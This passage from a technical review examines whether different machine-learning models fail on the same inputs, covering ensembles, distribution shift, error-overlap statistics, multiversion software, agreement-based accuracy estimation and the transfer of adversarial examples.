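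This is consistent with the large gains from combining ResNet-50 with zero-shot ALIGN, which learned from different data. Abe and colleagues name extra training data as an exception to their finding that methods for increasing diversity fail.

In the earlier paper *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) questioned whether even the ordinary differences between random starts offer any special benefit. They compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one wider network that performed equally well on CIFAR-10. For each test image, they measured how much each improved on a single ResNet-18. These improvements had a correlation of 0.81, about as high as one would expect between two equally good ensembles. The ensemble and the wider network therefore improved predictions on mostly the same images.

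Despite that result, Abe and colleagues describe ensembles as a reliable way to improve accuracy, because training a single network that performs as well isn't always straightforward. The choice between an ensemble and a larger network may depend on cost. The evidence also concerns networks trained on the same data. CLIP learned from different data, so a larger ResNet wouldn't necessarily correctly classify the images that CLIP gets right.

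Later work has not settled how much diversity an ensemble needs. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) says that the value of deliberately adding diversity is debated, especially for large models, and that the usual randomness in training is often enough. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) studies ensembles of models that generate images. Changing the members' starting weights made their outputs more varied but did not improve the ensembles.

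Making the members too similar may also hurt an ensemble. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) compares separately trained networks with BatchEnsemble, which uses fewer computing resources because its members share most of their weights. The separate networks were more accurate on CIFAR-10, reaching 95.2%, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. The paper also tests whether BatchEnsemble's members are too alike. Even if they are, that would support training the networks separately, not rewarding them for disagreeing.

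## Do different models fail together when the data change?

After rescaling, ordinary models' accuracies on ImageNet and ImageNetV2 lie so close to a line that a model's accuracy on one dataset predicts its accuracy on the other to within about a percentage point. Mania and Sra proved that accuracies roughly follow such a line if two conditions hold. First, a more accurate model gets right every image that a less accurate one gets right. Second, the two datasets are close, in a sense that depends on the models.

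To define closeness, take any three models and sort the images into eight groups according to which of the three are right. Two groups don't matter, the images that all three get right and those that all three miss, because a change in their size affects all three accuracies equally. For each of the other six, let P be the group's share of the original dataset and Q its share of the new one. Closeness requires that

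(1 − δ₁)P − ν₁ ≤ Q ≤ (1 + δ₂)P + ν₂.

The δ values limit how much a group can shrink or grow in proportion to its size, and the ν values allow a small extra change. Mania and Sra measured all 274,560 such groups for their 66 ImageNet models. ImageNet and ImageNetV2 meet the condition with δ₁ = 0.31, δ₂ = 0.38, ν₁ = 0.005 and ν₂ = 0.008. A group may therefore shrink by about a third or grow by almost two fifths, plus an extra change of less than a percentage point.

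### Why neither condition is enough alone

Suppose that three models are right on 60%, 70% and 80% of the original images, and that they are ordered, meaning each model gets right every image that a weaker one does. The middle model then gets right a band of 10% of the images that the weakest model misses, and the best model gets right a further band of 10%. If a shift multiplied both bands by the same number, the middle model's accuracy would stay halfway between the other two. Under the limits measured for ImageNetV2, the worst case is that one band grows to 13.8% while the other shrinks to 6.9%. The middle model then lies half the difference, 3.45 points, from the line through the other two. The ν terms add about two points, so it can lie at most 5.5 points off the line.

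If the models instead make independent errors, the middle model is right and the weakest wrong on 28% of all images, and the reverse is true on 18%. The middle model's ten-point lead is the difference between these two large shares, so moderate changes in both can reverse it. In Mania and Sra's example, the 28% falls to 18.4% and the 18% rises to 25.7%, within the same limits. The weakest, middle and strongest models then score 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6% on the new data, which puts the middle model below the weakest and 16.3 points off the line.

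Ordering without closeness isn't enough to keep the models on the line either. If the shift can resize the bands freely, the images that all three models get right might fall from 60% to 50%, the next band might grow from 10% to 40%, and the last might vanish. The models would still be ordered, but they would score 50%, 90% and 90%, which puts the middle one 20 points off the line.

Real models are only roughly ordered. Mania and Sra calculated that for models with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% and dominance probabilities of at most 5%, the middle model can lie up to 8.4 points from the line through the other two. Their general bound allows deviations of about 11 points over the testbed's full range of accuracies, 21% to 83%, even for perfectly ordered models. The largest deviation they observed was 4.4 points, so the theorem rules out large departures from a straight line but doesn't fully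 explain why the real trend is so close to one.

The linear trend can also appear when the theorem's bound is very weak. This happens between CIFAR-10 and its newer test set, CIFAR-10.1, where some small groups of images grow so much that δ₂ has to be 1.7. Mania and Sra also don't explain why models are so nearly ordered.

### How a model can leave the line

A model that lies further off the line than the theorem allows must violate at least one of the theorem's conditions. It may correctly classify many images that more accurate models miss, which violates the ordering condition. Or it may do well on a kind of image that is rare in the original data but common in the new data. Including that model then shows that the two datasets are not close.

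When Mania and Sra revised their paper in 2021, CLIP was the only model they knew of with improved robustness on ImageNetV2. They guessed that CLIP broke the ordering but did not test this. Andreassen and colleagues later measured high dominance probabilities for robust models, which confirmed the guess. Those measurements don't show whether CLIP also breaks the closeness condition.

Unusual errors make effective robustness possible but don't guarantee it. The theorem limits deviations in both directions, so a model that breaks the ordering can end up above or below the line. In the example with independent errors, the middle model ends up far below the line. CLIP with a fitted classifier also made unusual errors, but it had almost no effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Unusual errors help a model only if the images that it alone gets right become more common after the shift, relative to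 those that it alone gets wrong.

### Networks on altered pictures

A tight linear trend in accuracy doesn't show whether models fail on the same images after a shift. Geirhos and colleagues' tests of sixteen networks on line drawings, silhouettes and cue conflict images provide more direct evidence. Meding and colleagues report average kappas between these networks of 0.62, 0.48 and 0.67 on the three sets. On ordinary ImageNet images, they found kappas of around 0.7 between variants of ResNet-18, and the 66 models in Mania and Sra's testbed averaged roughly 0.6. Altering the pictures evidently didn't make the networks' failures independent.

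The networks averaged only 18% accuracy on the cue conflict images and 23% on the line drawings. Two networks with 23% accuracy would both fail on 59% of the images if their errors were independent, and on 70% if kappa were 0.6. So most of their joint failures would occur even if they shared no weakness.

The kappas may also be too high because they rely on the conversion to 16 broad categories, which Qian and colleagues found can inflate them. The size of the overlap on altered pictures is therefore uncertain.

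### Why overlap rises with the error rate

Some recent studies measure overlap without correcting for accuracy. They take all the examples that at least one of two models gets wrong, and report the share that both get wrong. If both models have the error rate e and their errors are independent, this raw overlap is

e² / (2e − e²) = e / (2 − e).

If two models err independently, the raw overlap between their errors is 0.05 when both have an error rate of 10%, 0.14 at 25%, and 0.33 at 50%. A shift that makes every model worse therefore raises the raw overlap even if their errors are unrelated. Kappa corrects for accuracy, so it doesn't rise for this reason alone.

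*Modality Fault Lines* (Kang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports raw overlap for 14 multimodal models on 273 multiple-choice questions about pictures or video with sound. The researchers damaged the inputs but did not remove any of them entirely. For instance, they dropped words from the text, added noise to the picture or muted part of the sound. Overlap rose from 0.17 on clean inputs to 0.42 under the strongest combined damage to text and pictures, and to 0.49 when they damaged the sound as well.

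The published accuracies can be used to estimate how much of this is due to chance. The last two columns below are calculated as if the models were equally accurate.

| Inputs | Average error rate | Measured overlap | Overlap by chance | Approximate kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 26% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Text and pictures damaged | 34% | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.4 |
| Text, pictures and sound damaged | 35% | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.5 |

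The error rates for damaged inputs are averages over several conditions, while the measured overlaps come from the strongest one, where the models probably did worse. But even an error rate of 45% would produce an overlap of only 0.29 by chance, so chance doesn't explain most of the increase. The average pair of models failed almost independently on clean inputs but shared many failures on heavily damaged ones.

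A small set of questions was hard for most of the models, which the average over pairs does not show. Even with clean inputs, there were 17 questions that at least ten of the 14 models got wrong. Independent errors would produce fewer than one such question. The number rose to 103 and 122 under the two strongest kinds of damage.

Human reviewers checked a sample of the damaged versions of these questions and found that the original answer was no longer defensible for about 12% of those with damaged text and pictures, and for 15% of those with all three damaged. If the 15% rate held for all 273 questions, about 41 would lack a defensible answer, which could explain at most about a third of the 122 that most models failed. Damaging the inputs can therefore create the same problem as wrong labels in ImageNet.

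When the picture was very noisy, all 14 models also did worse with slightly damaged text than with heavily damaged text. Kang and colleagues suggest that models rely more on the picture once the text is obviously damaged, though their experiments don't show that this is the cause. Six of the 14 models are versions of Google's Gemini, so the 14 results are not independent.

### Separating the test data from the training data

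*Ten Architectures, One Error* reports raw overlap for a different kind of shift. Its ten models classified the pixels of a farmland scene by land cover. Researchers usually choose training and test pixels at random from the same scene, and in such a split, 48% of the test pixels touched a training pixel. Keeping the two sets apart, with the same amount of training data, lowered the models' average score by 0.147 on a 0-to-1 scale.

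In the separated test, 30% of the pixels missed by at least one model were missed by seven or more. This figure isn't corrected for accuracy either, but chance could hardly explain it. If ten models each missed a fifth of the pixels independently, only about 0.1% of the pixels missed by at least one model would be missed by seven or more. The paper doesn't report the overlap for the random split, so it doesn't show whether separating the data made the failures more alike or whether they were already alike.

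In one run, all ten models misclassified the same 1,779 pixels, and 83% of their errors on those pixels were due to mistaking one particular class for another. Fields of these two classes never touch, so nearby pixels of the wrong class can't have caused these errors. The paper attributes them to the light that the fields reflect, which is too similar for any model to tell the two classes apart.

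However, the models mislabeled the first class as the second 14,842 times and the second as the first only 424 times. Perhaps part of the first class looks unlike its training examples. If so, the ten architectures failed together because they had all learned from the same pixels, and models trained on other fields might not share the error.

### Pictures ordered by their difficulty for people

Xu and colleagues use kappa, so their results on shifted images account for changes in accuracy. To rank their 65 distortions by difficulty, they converted people's accuracy on each to logits, then subtracted the mean and divided by the standard deviation for undistorted images. The scores fell into four groups: almost undistorted, moderately hard, very hard, and unrecognisable, where people did no better than guessing.

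The kappa between two people was fairly high on moderately hard pictures and similar for most kinds of distortion. It was lower and more variable on very hard pictures, and close to zero on unrecognisable ones. People's errors became less alike as they became more frequent, the opposite of what Kang and colleagues found for multimodal models. Raw overlap would have risen in both studies, because it rises with the error rate. Xu and colleagues suggest that mild distortion makes everyone misidentify the same ambiguous pictures, while severe distortion affects each person differently.

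Convolutional networks' errors resembled people's more than vision transformers' errors did on moderately hard pictures, but less on very hard ones. With strong blur or noise, the convolutional networks' kappa with people was close to zero.

Independent errors are not necessarily useful. Two observers who guess at random among 16 categories make independent errors, but both are wrong 88% of the time. Xu and colleagues don't compare models with one another, so their study doesn't show whether networks' shared errors also become less common as pictures get harder.

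### Different architectures on corrupted images

Models with the same accuracy on ordinary images can react very differently to corruption. In *Assessing the Impact of Diversity on the Resilience of Deep Learning Ensembles*, Rosales, Munoz and Paulitsch tested twelve models on ImageNet images with a pattern of lines over them. The table shows six of the results.

| Model | Ordinary ImageNet | With lines |
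|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, pre-trained without labels | 75.3% | 21.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.9% | 35.0% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 74.8% | 51.1% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 82.9% | 51.9% |
| Swin-Tiny, a small vision transformer | 81.3% | 55.3% |
| DeiT-Base, a vision transformer | 83.3% | 64.1% |

The first three models score within about a point of each other on ordinary images but almost 30 points apart on corrupted ones. EfficientNet-B7 must correctly classify at least 16% of the corrupted images that the ordinary ResNet-50 misses. A small vision transformer also did better than convolutional networks with two or three times as many parameters, but these models' training methods differ too.

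Rosales and colleagues conclude that ensembles with varied architectures are typically not more resilient to corruption, even though mixing architectures made the members differ more than training them to disagree did. The best results came from a training objective that balanced the accuracy of the individual members against that of the whole ensemble.

The gaps in accuracy may explain part of this. Suppose that ResNet-50 is right and DeiT-Base wrong on 5% of the images. On ordinary images, DeiT-Base is 7.5 points more accurate, so it is right and ResNet-50 wrong on about 12.5%. To beat DeiT-Base alone, an ensemble of the two has to be right on more than 71% of the images that only one of them gets right. With lines over the images, DeiT-Base leads by 29 points, and the ensemble would need to be right on more than 87% of such images. The corruption makes the weaker model less useful to the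 ensemble even if it is still right on as many of the images that the stronger one gets wrong.

### One model as a backup for another

Engineers may add a second model to catch the first one's failures. If both have the error rate e and their errors have the correlation ρ, then

share of inputs on which both fail = e² + ρe(1 − e).

If two models each have an error rate e of 10% and fail independently, both fail on 1% of inputs. If their failures have a correlation ρ of 0.5, both fail on 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%. The second model, used as a backup, is then right on (1 − ρ)(1 − e), or 45%, of the first model's failures, compared with 90% if the failures were independent.

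| Each model's error rate | Both fail, independent errors | Both fail, correlation 0.5 | First model's failures that the backup gets right, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 45% |
| 25% | 6.3% | 15.6% | 37.5% |
| 50% | 25% | 37.5% | 25% |

A shift that raises the error rate makes the backup less effective even if the correlation stays the same. If the correlation also rises, as it apparently did for the multimodal models, the backup becomes even less effective.

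Changing conditions can also create a correlation where none existed. Two camera systems might each fail on 2% of inputs in clear weather and 50% in fog, with errors that are independent within each condition. From tests in clear weather, one would expect both to fail on 0.04% of inputs. If a tenth of the inputs come from foggy days, both actually fail on 2.5%. Squaring each system's overall error rate of 6.8% would give only 0.5%.

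Software engineers have faced the same question. Some safety-critical systems run several programs that separate teams wrote to the same specification, in the hope that the programs won't fail together. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million random inputs.

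Most of the programs were very reliable, but two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if their failures were independent. The students had worked separately but tended to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. The experiment used one problem and student programmers, so the factor of ten may not apply elsewhere, but it showed that engineers can't assume programs will fail independently just because the teams that wrote them didn't communicate.

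A later theory by Littlewood and Miller explains what separate development can and can't achieve. Rosales, Munoz and Paulitsch (2023), in *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity*, apply it to neural networks. For each input x, let θ(x) be the chance that a program fails on x if a team develops it by a given method. For programs from two methods, A and B,

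average chance that both fail = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

If both teams use the same method, the covariance equals the variance of the difficulty, which can't be negative and is zero only if every input is equally hard. So two teams that work separately but use the same method should expect more joint failures than if their failures were independent.

Different methods could fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Suppose that half the inputs are night scenes, and that method A fails on 19% of these and 1% of day scenes. Suppose also that method B has the opposite pattern, and that the two methods' failures are independent within each type of scene. Each method then fails on 10% of inputs overall, but both fail on only 0.19%, compared with 1% if their failures were independent overall. If B instead has the same pattern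 as A, both fail on 1.81%.

Rosales and colleagues overstate the case when they write that failures will be negatively correlated if different inputs are difficult for different methods. The correlation can be negative but need not be, because two methods may differ on many inputs and still fail most often on the same ones, as ordinary ImageNet models do. Rosales and colleagues also point out that designers of neural networks don't make most of the relevant choices directly. Which inputs are difficult for a network depends on its architecture, data and training procedure, so it is hard to design two networks with opposite weaknesses.

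### Estimating accuracy from disagreement

When data change, engineers often have new images but no labels, so they can't measure accuracy. They can still measure how often two models give the same answer. In *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022), Baek and colleagues compared how often pairs of neural networks agree on familiar data and on shifted data. They found that when the networks' accuracies on shifted data fall along a line when plotted against their accuracies on familiar data, the rates of agreement do too, and the two lines have nearly the same slope and intercept.

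This makes it possible to estimate accuracy on the new data without labels. Suppose one pair of networks agrees on 80% of the familiar images and 70% of the new ones, and another pair on 90% and 82%. The line through these two results rises 1.2 percentage points for each percentage point of agreement on the familiar images. On that line, a network known to be right on 85% of the familiar images should be right on about 76% of the new ones. The actual method uses many pairs and first rescales the percentages, much like the logit fit for ImageNetV2.

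The method relies on networks disagreeing more as they become less accurate. If a shift brought in new images that made all the networks give the same wrong answer, accuracy would fall without a drop in agreement. Baek and colleagues observed the match between the two lines in experiments, so it need not hold for every new dataset. It also appeared to hold only for neural networks. When the accuracies stray from a line, the rates of agreement tend to do so too, so a scattered plot of agreement is a reason not to trust the estimate.

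The networks must also differ enough from each other. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) examines the now common practice of lightly fine-tuning several copies of one large pre-trained model. Training the copies on the same examples in a different order, or on different subsets, did not reliably produce the right line. Starting each copy's last layer from different random weights did, and so did combining models with different pre-training data. Copies that are too similar agree even where they are wrong, which makes the estimated accuracy too high.

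### When someone chooses the inputs

An adversarial example is an image altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier gets it wrong. An image made to fool one network often fools others too, including networks with a different architecture. Researchers call this transfer. Transfer is far from certain, and it is usually harder to make a second network give one particular wrong answer than any wrong answer. Meding and colleagues connect transfer to earlier evidence that different models have very similar decision boundaries, the borders in the space of possible images where a model's answer switches from one class to another.

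Images made to fool one model can also fool others, so attackers don't need access to the model they want to fool. They can train a substitute, create images that it misclassifies, and try those on the target. A second model protects less against attacks than against accidental errors, because attackers choose the inputs. Two models may fail together on only 1% of ordinary images, but an attacker who can produce images that fool both can make them fail together far more often. Testing a backup against attacks therefore requires images made to fool both models at once.
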